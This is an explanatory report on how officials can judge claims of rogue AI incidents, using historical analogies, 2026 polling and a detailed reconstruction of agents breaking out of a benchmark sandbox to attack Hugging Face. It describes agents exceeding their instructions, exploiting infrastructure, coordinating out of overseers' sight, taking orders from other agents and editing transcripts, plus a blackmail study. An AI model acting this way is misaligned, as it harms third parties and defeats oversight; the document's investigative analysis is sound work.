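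The most useful warning for AI may be how the mistaken report came to be accepted. Within weeks of the reported attack, the Pacific commands and a Defense Department team had each reviewed the events and confirmed it, but they relied largely on the same crews and signals. Cline later recalled that analysts doubted the navy's reports but had orders to give only the facts, without commenting on the quality of the evidence, because Johnson disliked uncertainty. If three agencies confirm that a model escaped and all three relied on the developer's summary, an official should count them as one source.

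### What does not carry over

An AI agent that breaks into another company's systems may leave traces in that company's logs. Hugging Face had reported the July intrusion into its systems to law enforcement before OpenAI admitted responsibility. In 1964 the only party in the gulf besides the United States was North Vietnam. It truthfully denied the second attack, but few people in Washington were inclined to believe it.

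Rival companies and foreign government institutes can often give the model the same task and see what it does, whereas senators in 1968 had no way to rerun the night of 4 August. Anthropic relied on a comparison of this kind when it disputed the Fable order. Such tests show what a model can do, but not what it did in a particular incident. They are also impossible if the developer has withdrawn the model or never released it.

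AI companies employ many people who talk to journalists and sometimes resign in public, as Jacob Coxon did. By contrast, many officials doubted the second Tonkin attack in 1964, but most kept quiet for years. This difference could disappear quickly if the government classified an AI incident, because staff who talked would risk prosecution.

### Two famous cases are not a sample

Tonkin and Northwoods are famous because they are unusual, and they don't show how often officials invent or inflate threats. Nobody has a full list of security claims from which to calculate a rate, and historians have probably missed some successful pretexts. Even if we had a rate for naval battles in the 1960s, we could infer little about AI from it.

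On 18 September 1964, two other American destroyers on the same kind of patrol in the Gulf of Tonkin reported that boats were following them. They fired almost 300 rounds and claimed to have sunk as many as five boats. The Joint Chiefs prepared another retaliatory strike but also ordered a search for wreckage, which found no debris and no oil. Johnson did not retaliate. In under seven weeks, American ships had reported one real attack and two imaginary encounters, and only one of the two false reports led to bombing and a new grant of power. Three reports are too few to estimate how often false alarms become pretexts, but they show that a false alarm need not become one if someone looks for physical evidence first.

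The Gulf of Tonkin also shows that reasonable suspicions can be wrong. In August 1964 the administration wanted a congressional resolution, was hiding its raids on North Vietnam and gave a false account of who had fired first. Someone who knew all this might reasonably have concluded that the attack of 2 August was faked, but it was real. The next major escalation, the bombing campaign of 1965, also followed a real attack, this time on an American base.

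Famous cases are useful mainly for disproving claims that something cannot happen. Tonkin shows that a false claim can arise without anyone lying, and Northwoods shows that officials can consider staging an incident. Details of both cases stayed secret for decades, so the fact that nobody has yet exposed a faked AI incident is little reassurance, though it is not evidence that one has occurred.

### Questions for a judge

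Tonkin suggests asking these questions about the evidence:

- What did the people closest to the event report first, and did they later express doubts? Herrick's messages were more accurate than anything Washington told Congress that week.
- Can an independent expert compare the original record with the translation or summary? A single word persuaded Sharp, and the original text has since gone missing.
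- How many records bear on the event, and how many has the claimant handed over?
- What traces would a real incident have left, and did anyone look for them before acting?
- Do the separate confirmations rely on the same source?
- What was the claimant doing just before the incident? The raids did not make the first attack any less real, but Congress needed to know about them.

Northwoods suggests asking about preparation:

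- Did anyone ask for a pretext before the incident supplied one? A judge should look for dated requests and proposals.
- Who would have had to take part in staging the incident, and can investigators question them without their superiors present?
- Which other offices received copies of the relevant papers? The claimant's own file may be incomplete, and a copy held elsewhere may be the only one left.

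## How fear of AI and science fiction affect belief in rogue-AI claims

The sailors in the Gulf of Tonkin were expecting an attack when they reported one that had not happened. Many people now expect AI to do something terrible and have seen in films what it might look like. This could make them too quick to believe a minister who blames a blackout on an escaped model. It could also make them dismiss a true report because it sounds like a film. Polls show that many people fear AI, but there is little evidence on whether this fear changes what they believe about a particular incident.

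### What Americans told pollsters in autumn 2026

Pollsters questioned Americans about AI repeatedly in September and October 2026, soon after Jacob Coxon's warning and while July's break-in at Hugging Face was still in the news. The share who seemed to fear extinction ranged from about a sixth to nearly three-quarters, depending on the question. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) reports that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could "potentially threaten human survival". The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that in an ABC News, *Washington Post* and Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults on 9–13 October, only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction.

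In Politico's online poll of 2,064 adults on 13–15 September, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). The Express Tribune's headline, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), is accurate only when all three groups are included, and the largest group chose the mildest of the three answers. A claim that most Americans expect AI to kill them is therefore worth checking against the question asked.

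People worry more about other people using AI to do harm than about AI acting alone. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about the former and 33% about autonomous agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported the same order in a CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September. Hacking is the danger people find easiest to imagine, since 73% in the ABC poll saw a high risk of AI breaking into secure computer systems. Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) reported that, a year earlier, nearly nine in ten had told Gallup that foreign governments were at least somewhat likely to attack the United States with AI within 20 years. Much of the public would therefore find it plausible that an AI had attacked the grid, and at least as plausible that criminals or a foreign state had used one to do it.

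Few people trust those who would make such a claim. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact* reports that 67% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, and 59% had little or none in companies to develop it responsibly. But these questions are about competence and good conduct, and someone who thinks a company is reckless may still believe it when it admits to an accident, perhaps more readily than if they thought it careful.

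None of these polls seems to have asked whether people believed OpenAI's account of the July break-in, or any other developer's account of an incident. The closest is a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, in which 69% said they had followed the news that big AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. That question measured attention rather than belief, so a politician who says that the public believes the rogue-AI stories, or has seen through them, is guessing.

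### Support for control came before the incidents

Most of the public support for restraining AI was already there before the summer's break-ins. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (Verasight, 2026) found that 80% of 1,690 adults polled on 18–19 June, a month before OpenAI's disclosure, supported giving the federal government authority to block a risky AI system. A week earlier, 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, according to *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026). *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 12 July that 69% would make AI companies hand half their stock to a public fund. The article connects this finding to layoffs in the technology industry, so money probably mattered more to respondents than fear of escaped models.

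The incidents may have changed public opinion less than one would expect from the headlines. Quinnipiac found that 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same share as in March. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who saw AI as harming society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, a small enough change that it could be due to chance.

People who support "control" of AI also support different things. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten adults want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. Audits might satisfy some of them. In the Politico poll, 48% favoured a pause in development and 31% wanted it to continue. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing down would be good and 13% said it would be bad. None of these questions was about an official taking over a developer's data centres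 on evidence that nobody else had seen.

Politicians can still cite polls about AI. When Senator Sanders called AI a national emergency in December, he said that 70% of Americans opposed AI data centres in their communities and 81% thought Congress was not doing enough, according to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a "National Emergency"*. These figures are good reasons for Congress to debate a law, but they are not evidence about any particular incident.

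Opinion could move much further after an incident that hurt people. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rob Wiblin predicted that a severe enough event would make the public furious, and that interfering with AI companies might then become popular for its own sake. Legislators joining the debate would typically know much less about AI than the few who work on it now. Wiblin wants stronger regulation, but his forecast is plausible. It implies that pressure on the people judging a rogue-AI claim would peak when they had the least evidence.

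### What experiments show about films and wording

Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press that people relate to *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody". But his main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). People can mention a film without having formed their opinions from it, so researchers need experiments to find out how films affect what people believe.

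In the best-known study, *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?*, Young and Carpenter (2018) surveyed Americans about autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person approving each one. They also asked how familiar respondents were with frightening films featuring armed machines, and reminded some of them of science fiction before asking for their views. People who had seen more of the films opposed the weapons more, especially if they were politically active. The reminder by itself had no clear effect, though it sometimes strengthened the link between watching the films and opposing the weapons.

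The link between watching films and opposing killer robots is only a correlation. People who already distrust armed machines may enjoy films in which the machines are the villains, or something else about film fans may explain their views. The researchers could not randomly assign a lifetime of watching films. They could randomly assign the reminder, but it was the weaker influence. They also measured opposition to a policy, and a person can oppose killer robots without believing a claim that one has killed someone.

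Headlines can increase fear of AI. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments with 10,800 participants for *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*. Some participants read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, and others read about its present harms or its benefits. Participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe throughout, and the catastrophic headlines made them more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms. This counts against AlgorithmWatch's suggestion that talk of extinction is a distraction. However, participants read only a few headlines in a survey, and hearing the same warning for three years may affect people differently.

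Human-like descriptions of an AI system affect whom people hold responsible. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), Epstein, Levine and colleagues described the system to some participants as a tool that an artist used to make a picture, and to others as an agent that created the work. The second description led people to see the system as more human-like and to give it more of the responsibility. An official who says that a model "decided" to open the breakers may in the same way influence how people answer the third of the five questions, whether the system acted without human direction. In *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"* (2022), Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues also found, in two studies of 397 and 622 people, that labels such as "computer program", "algorithm" and "AI" changed how complex a system seemed and how much people trusted it.

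In all these experiments, participants either gave opinions or judged events they had no reason to doubt. Nobody seems to have tested whether the word "rogue", or a picture of a red-eyed robot beside the story, makes people more likely to believe a specific report of an incident, so the claim that science fiction makes people fall for faked incidents is still a hypothesis. A good test would show half the participants dramatic versions of both true and false reports, and the other half plain versions. If drama raised belief in the false reports from 30% to 50% and in the true ones from 60% to 80%, it would have made people more credulous but no worse at telling the two apart. If it raised belief in false reports and lowered belief in true ones, people would be worse at telling them apart, which would be much more serious.

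### The drone that never killed its operator

In late May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, but a human operator could forbid a strike. As he told it, the drone killed the operator because the operator kept it from earning points. After its trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the tower that carried the operator's orders.

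The society included this in its online summary of the conference and asked in the heading whether Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, was already here. The story spread around the world on 1 June. An Air Force spokeswoman told the website Insider that the service had not run such a simulation. On 2 June the society added a correction in which Hamilton said he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military.

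The film reference helped the story spread, but people also had better reasons to believe it. Hamilton held the relevant job, was speaking to other professionals, and appeared to be reporting a result. The story's logic is also sound, because researchers have long known that a system trained to collect points may collect them in ways its designers never wanted. Hamilton said in the correction that the outcome was plausible and that the Air Force did not need to run the experiment to know it.

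The story failed the first of the five questions because the event had not happened. A reporter could have discovered this by asking when the simulation ran, what software it used or who had watched it. Once the story was famous, correcting it took about a day, because its only source was willing to admit his mistake and the Air Force had nothing to gain from it. An energy minister who wanted control of a developer's data centres would have less reason to correct such a story.

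The break-in at Hugging Face did happen, so it would be just as wrong to treat the drone story as proof that AI agents never work around the people supervising them.

### Moltbook and the bots that were people

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Within days people were sharing screenshots in which agents appeared to found a religion, complain about their owners and discuss how to talk without humans listening. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called it the most incredible "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. One post he shared was a call for private spaces where people could not observe the bots.

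*MIT Technology Review* reported in early February that a person had written that post. At about the same time, the security firm Wiz published findings showing that some 17,000 people were behind 1.5 million registered agents. Outsiders made these corrections within about a week, because the site's poor security let them look at its records. If a government had classified those records, the screenshots might still be the best evidence anyone had.

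The posts were plausible because most of the set-up was real. Agents on the site did write posts. Many visitors had also come to see posts about bots plotting in private.

Even the genuine posts were weak evidence that the agents were planning anything. Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, including many stories about rebellious machines, so a model that is put on a website for robots and invited to talk may well write what robots say in stories. The same problem could arise with a transcript after the minister's blackout. "I will not let them switch me off" would make a striking headline, but a model could have picked up the line from fiction, or a forger who knew the same films could have typed it. A record of which commands reached which breakers would be much stronger evidence.

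### Why people may dismiss a true report

President Trump's "hoax" remark is the bluntest example of disbelief, but milder forms are probably more common. Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją. Zostały nam cztery lata?* reports that some commentators, who had heard similar things before, did not believe Coxon when he denied that his warning was marketing. Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping* traces the habit of announcing a product together with its dangers back to GPT-4 in March 2023. When Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026 because it said the model was too powerful, Altman mocked this as "fear-based marketing", and OpenAI then restricted a security tool of its own.

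The same article mentions an email from around that time that promoted ChatGPT as a way to draft a kind text asking to reschedule a meeting. People who mostly use AI for such tasks may find it hard to imagine an agent breaking into a company, and may also be overconfident in their own judgement. A researcher quoted in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) said after a survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026 that using AI seemed to increase people's confidence "considerably faster" than their knowledge.

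Weather forecasters have studied the effect of repeated warnings for longer and have better evidence. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, examined American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. After allowing for other differences, they found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share, roughly the typical gap between areas, was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths.

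LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, found a smaller effect in the laboratory. Volunteers decided whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that sometimes gave false alarms. Very high and very low false-alarm rates both led to worse decisions, but reducing the rate slightly made no significant difference. People made better decisions and followed the advice more often when the forecast also included the probability of freezing.

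AI warnings are harder to check than tornado warnings. A tornado warning covers the next hour or so, and everybody can see whether the tornado came. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within ten years at more than 10%. If the chance were exactly 10% and spread evenly over the decade, it would be less than 0.1% in any given month, so we could learn almost nothing from a quiet month about whether he was right. But a listener who hears the warning every few weeks and sees nothing happen may count each one as a false alarm. They may then also doubt a report of something that has already happened, which should be judged on its own evidence.

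An opinion column in Mint shows how far people can go in discounting AI warnings. Its author, who writes about persuasion, suggests that reports of OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face advertise the power of AI to investors, and that such talk often means the opposite of what it says. By that reasoning, no warning could be evidence of danger, because a more alarming report would only be a better advertisement. The author also claims that the people shaping the story avoid blaming any particular company, although the first headline quoted in the column names OpenAI. The author accepts that AI agents may soon be able to do unprecedented harm, but a reader could easily conclude that the break-in was staged.

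Sensible attempts to calm people down can also mislead them. Tom's Guide's *AI gone wild* helpfully corrects the headlines by explaining that a "rogue" agent has not become conscious, and compares it to a navigation app that sends a car through a playground because that is the shortest route. The article then says readers need not worry, partly because these incidents "usually happen inside controlled sandbox testing environments". It also says developers confine agents to sandboxes from which they cannot reach outside networks, but OpenAI's agents got out of one.

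So far, alarm does not seem to have made most Americans indifferent, since about three-quarters told Reuters/Ipsos that AI companies were doing too little to prevent serious harm. But people can worry about AI in general and still ignore the next report of an incident, though no poll has tested whether they do.

### Restating the claim in plain words

Someone judging a rogue-AI claim cannot measure how much a film has influenced them, but they can remove the film's language from the claim by writing down what the claimant says happened, using only words that a record could confirm. They can then see how much of the claim is left. The table lists what to ask about each dramatic word.

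| Word in the claim | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Escaped | Which boundary did the agent cross, and did its weights leave the developer's machines? |
| Rogue | Which instruction or limit did it break, and who had set it? |
| Attacked | Which systems did it enter, and what changed on them? |
| Decided, wanted | Which actions or lines of the transcript does this word summarise? |
| Swarm | How many agents were there, who started them, and did they share instructions? |

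An energy minister might say that a rogue AI has escaped and attacked the grid. A plain version of this claim might be that between 19:02 and 19:06 an agent running on a developer's account sent commands that opened fourteen circuit breakers, and that nobody at the utility had authorised them. If the minister's staff can provide those details, investigators can check them, and the dramatic words have done no great harm. If the staff can say only that the power failed while a developer was testing a model nearby, the accusation depended entirely on the words "rogue" and "escaped".

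Treated this way, the drone story is only a colonel's description of something that might happen, and Moltbook is a website where people and chatbots wrote posts. But the July incident is still serious because, during a test with lowered safeguards, hundreds of agents left their test environment and broke into another company's servers. Anyone who had dismissed it because it sounded like a film would have to reconsider.

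Reassuring phrases such as "only a test", "user error" and "just optimising" need the same scrutiny as "rogue", because they can obscure just as much. For example, Amazon's explanation of its December outage left out what the agent had done with its excess access.

It is best to write and date the plain version before reading the commentary. If the claimant later changes the story, the judge can then see which facts have changed and which are only described differently.

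## How to establish whether a model acted on its own

Investigators can test a plainly worded claim in six steps. They should start with the victim's records, which the claimant is usually least able to write or edit, and end with experiments on the model.

| Step | What it can exclude | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the event from the victim's records | An invented event or an inflated scale | Who or what did it |
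| Link it to a model and an operator | Blaming the wrong system | Whether a person was giving the orders |
| Recover the instructions | An order to do the harm | Pressure from the task, or habits from training |
| List which safeguards were off and which network routes were open | A claim that the model defeated protections that nobody had switched on | Whether someone left the gaps on purpose |
| Look for human intervention | People steering the agents, or watching and doing nothing | Intervention that left no record |
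| Rerun the task under the same conditions and safer ones | A feat the model cannot perform | What happened on the day |

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a good case to study because the victim, the developer and outside researchers have each published an account of it.

### The victim's records

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an intruder had entered part of the company's systems, taken credentials and reached some internal datasets. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to work from. It called the intruder "an autonomous AI agent system", although it did not know which model was involved.

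That turned out to be right, but the evidence published that day could not rule out a person behind the software. Hugging Face seems to have assumed a person was involved, since it wondered whether the attacker had broken the safeguards on a commercial model or downloaded a model without any.

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later, fuller timeline of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, which the company rebuilt from logs on an outside machine that the agents had been using. The third record came from outside both companies. According to SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a threat-monitoring firm had automatically catalogued two public repositories where the agents stored files, and it retrieved 510 of the 544 files listed there. Those files cover less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted more than four days, but outsiders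 can compare them with the two companies' accounts.

Together these records make it very hard to argue that nothing happened. They also limit how large the incident could have been. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with the models it offers to the public.

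### Matching the records to a model and an operator

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later, OpenAI learned from an alert that agents were misusing credentials inside its own research systems. Nothing in the alert indicated a connection to Hugging Face.

The link between the two companies' findings came on 20 July. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and they told Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with an intruder, and had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. The match is strong evidence because the companies had collected their records separately. Someone who wanted to take credit for another party's break-in, or to blame OpenAI for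 one, would have needed to plant matching details in both sets of records.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, then spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' transcripts. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), attributes about 95% of the agents to an unreleased research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The researchers could not rule out that other models played a small part.

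Investigators of the minister's blackout would need the same kind of match. A login name in the utility's records shows which account sent the commands. To show that a model was using the account, investigators would need the developer's record of the model producing those commands at those times.

### What the agents were told to do

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into software through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. They had instructions to use only that flaw, with a warning that any other method would fail. Those instructions did not direct them to Hugging Face.

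But many of the tasks were impossible. The benchmark's creators estimate that the specified flaw cannot be used to break into 30–40% of the targets, an unintended fault in the test. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). This figure may be lower than the creators' estimate because models had passed some of the impossible tasks by cheating. Those 198 tasks accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. OpenAI had also trained the research model to be unusually persistent, so it rarely gave up.

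Agents that got stuck looked for shortcuts in Artifactory, an internal store of software they could install. They noticed traces of other agents there and began leaving messages in folder names. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the benchmark's published paper and expected a scorer to check their transcripts to see how they got each flag. OpenAI's version didn't check transcripts, so they could have submitted the flags and passed. Hugging Face and OpenAI both described the attack as an attempt to steal answers. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, since many were already sure that their task had no answer.

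The agents often recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. One reasoned that attacking outside systems was "outside intended scope" but that its task was impossible and its peers were attacking them, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, but none did. A few agents refused to take part.

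No person ordered the attack, but people did much to shape the agents that carried it out. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate with other agents, and later found that training had sometimes rewarded them for exploiting their surroundings. The agents also took assignments from one another on the message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The hesitant agent took this as authorisation, although no person had given any.

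### "Escaped" and "badly contained"

OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking. The tests also ran without the standing instructions that customers' versions receive, and without the second model that can review risky actions. OpenAI has monitors that read a model's reasoning and alert staff, but it was not running them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made this estimate afterwards, so it may overstate how well the monitors would have worked.

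The sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet, but Artifactory did. The agents found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory and used them to make it send requests to the internet on their behalf.

Klonick wrote in July, before the detailed reports came out, that the models got out because "someone left the door open". Eric Brandwine, an Amazon engineer quoted in SC Media's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox*, similarly said the incident was less about models "going rogue" than about the controls around them. Klonick's description fits the message board, since an agent could post on it with only the permissions for installing software. It fits the route onto the internet less well, because the agents did escape in the sense that they had to discover flaws that neither OpenAI nor Artifactory's maker knew about.

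The tests were also badly contained. Agents had been getting onto the internet through Artifactory since May, and in late June some had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI patched and rebuilt Artifactory in early July and restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had set up a new message board and found another way out. After what happened in May and June, OpenAI could have expected another attempt, but it still ran the tests without its best monitors.

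OpenAI could still turn the models off, whichever of the two words is used. By 25 July it had stopped all use of the research model and locked away its weights.

### Whether people steered the agents, or watched them

OpenAI says that no human directed the agents. The best independent check on this comes from Wijk and colleagues, who were testing how complete their data were. They took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. If a person had been posting orders, those messages would have had no matching transcript. The small remainder could include a few such messages, but gaps in the transcripts are a more likely explanation.

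The check depends on records that OpenAI supplied, and agents had altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The researchers had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They caught it making errors and said they could not rule out that it had misled them.

The researchers also found that a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment at about 01:30 on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. They could not explain this, though they think some outside process killed the agents. It may have been a crash or an automatic limit. But if a member of staff stopped them, somebody at OpenAI may have known about the agents' behaviour a week before the company says it did. The records of what ended those runs should settle this, and an official judging the case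 should ask for them.

Townhall repeated the claim that OpenAI's engineers saw what was happening and let the test continue. This is true of an earlier episode. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using Artifactory as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call team advised that the test did not have to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports this episode and its date correctly. In late May, an internal team had also seen an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some of these signs.

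The primary reports do not mention anyone watching the attack on Hugging Face itself. OpenAI says it detected the agents on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut them out. OpenAI is the only source for that date, because the outside researchers' agreement did not cover how the company detected and handled the incident. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* quotes a critic, Marley Smith of the World Ethical Data Foundation, who asked whether OpenAI had left the agents unattended or had noticed them and been unable to contain them. On the published evidence, OpenAI left them unattended in July, after failing to act on what it had noticed in May and June.

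### Running the test again

A rerun can show which conditions led to a model's behavior, as well as what the model is able to do. Investigators should first recreate the original conditions in a sealed environment, then change one thing at a time. For the blackout, they could build a copy of the control room and give the model the same instructions and login. If the model opens the breakers only when told to reach its goal whatever the consequences, the minister's account leaves out the most important fact, which is that someone gave it that instruction.

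Nobody outside OpenAI has done this for the July attack. The company encrypted the research model and withdrew it from use, so Wijk and colleagues could not give it any tasks, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. That is a prudent way to treat a model that has attacked another company, but it prevents outsiders from rerunning the model behind about 95% of the agents. They can buy access to GPT-5.6 Sol, though normally with its safeguards on.

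After the incident, OpenAI built a new test to measure how often a model attacks infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. It reports that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. These results are preliminary, OpenAI has an interest in them, and "can" suggests that the fall was not always so large. If they hold up, the July attack is much stronger evidence of the danger of testing models without safeguards than of the risk from the product on sale.

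OpenAI and the outside researchers did not publish their findings until 26 August, about six weeks after the attack ended. An official who had to act on 21 July, when OpenAI came forward, could have confirmed the event and the operator, but would have had only the company's word for almost everything else.

### The tests run with Irregular

The incidents traced to tests run with the contractor Irregular give different results at the fourth step, although their headlines look similar. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 interactions in which its models could have reached the internet during security tests, and found three in which a model had targeted an outside organisation's real systems. An OpenAI model compromised an outside institution's website, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company's systems. *The New 'Rogue AI' Panic Doesn't Hold Up To Scrutiny*, published in the partisan newsletter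 The Dossier, collects these five cases and quotes the companies' explanations. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration" that had given its model internet access, and Irregular said that the incidents "did not involve a sandbox escape". Freedom Bunker's list adds a Google model.

In July the agents had to get past a barrier to reach the internet, whereas these models had a working connection from the start. The Dossier concludes that Anthropic's models did exactly what they were told, in an exercise that nobody had sealed off properly. That is a good reason not to say the models "escaped", but it does not fully explain what they did next. A model that attacks a real company because it believes it is in a simulation has made a mistake that its testers set up. If it notices that the company is real and carries on, it has done something closer to what the agents did in July. Only the transcripts can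 show which of these happened, and the answer may differ from case to case.

The Irregular cases are also not a reason to dismiss the break-in at Hugging Face. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI ran the test involved in the break-in on its own systems and described the Irregular incident as separate.

### The spying campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which said that a group backed by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. According to Anthropic, the agent did 80–90% of the work.

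Even if the account is entirely true, the model was not acting on its own. People chose the targets, approved the main steps and persuaded the model that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. The percentage measures how much of the work the attackers handed over to the model, not who was in charge.

The doubts were about the evidence. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, was among those who complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would let other organisations search their own records for the same attacker. Anthropic also did not name the victims, so outsiders could not take even the first step of the procedure. The company had to correct its announcement too, which had said the agent made thousands of requests per second. The corrected version said thousands of requests, often several per second, a far lower rate.

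None of this shows that Anthropic invented the campaign, and the company probably did catch someone misusing its product. It admitted that Claude had exaggerated its findings and made up credentials that did not work, which it would be unlikely to include if the report were only an advertisement. But the scale of the campaign and the 80–90% figure are still the company's unverified account.

### What a provoked result proves

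In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study designed to provoke bad behaviour, Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The researchers acknowledged that they had left the models little choice but to do harm or fail, and had seen no such behaviour in real use.

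The result is good evidence of capability. A model can read a stranger's email, recognise a threat to itself and write a blackmail note without anyone telling it to, so the claim that no model would ever do this is false. The result is not evidence of propensity, which is how often a model does something in actual use, so it doesn't show that 96% of office assistants, or any other share, will blackmail their users.

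To estimate the number of real cases from a test result, an investigator needs to know how often the tested situation arises in use. The expected number of cases is the number of uses, multiplied by the share of uses that resemble the test, multiplied by the rate in the test. If people use a model ten million times and one use in a million resembles the blackmail scenario, a rate of 96% would produce about ten cases. If one use in a thousand resembles it, there would be about 9,600. The test provides only the rate, and no one has good numbers for the share.

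Even the rate in the test is uncertain, because a model may suspect that it is being tested. In a variant of the experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs where it said the situation was a test. A model that suspects a test may therefore look safer than it is. But the researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so something else may explain part of the difference.

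The July attack shows how much a rate depends on which agents are counted. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in. But these agents had already found a crowd of others looking for ways to cheat, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in total. If there were 20,000, the 700 attackers were 3.5% of them. Neither figure is the rate for a customer's agent with its safeguards on. The outside researchers' agreement with OpenAI also excluded the questions of whether the July behaviour was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances.

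The July break-in was not a provoked incident in the sense used here, because no evidence has emerged that OpenAI wanted its agents to attack anyone. The company did, however, create most of the conditions that produced it. The blackmail result was provoked, but legitimately, because Anthropic published the set-up along with the 96% figure. An official who quotes that figure as grounds for taking control of a developer should have to describe the set-up too, including what else the model could have done.

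## How tamper-evident logs work and what they can prove

The outsiders who investigated the July break-in worked mostly from transcripts that OpenAI had stored and handed over. They had few ways to check that nobody had edited those files since the attack. A tamper-evident log would have given them a better way to check, because it is built so that anyone can detect later changes or deletions. It doesn't prevent tampering, since whoever holds a file can always alter or destroy it. It also doesn't show that an entry was true when someone wrote it.

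### From a notebook to a chain of hashes

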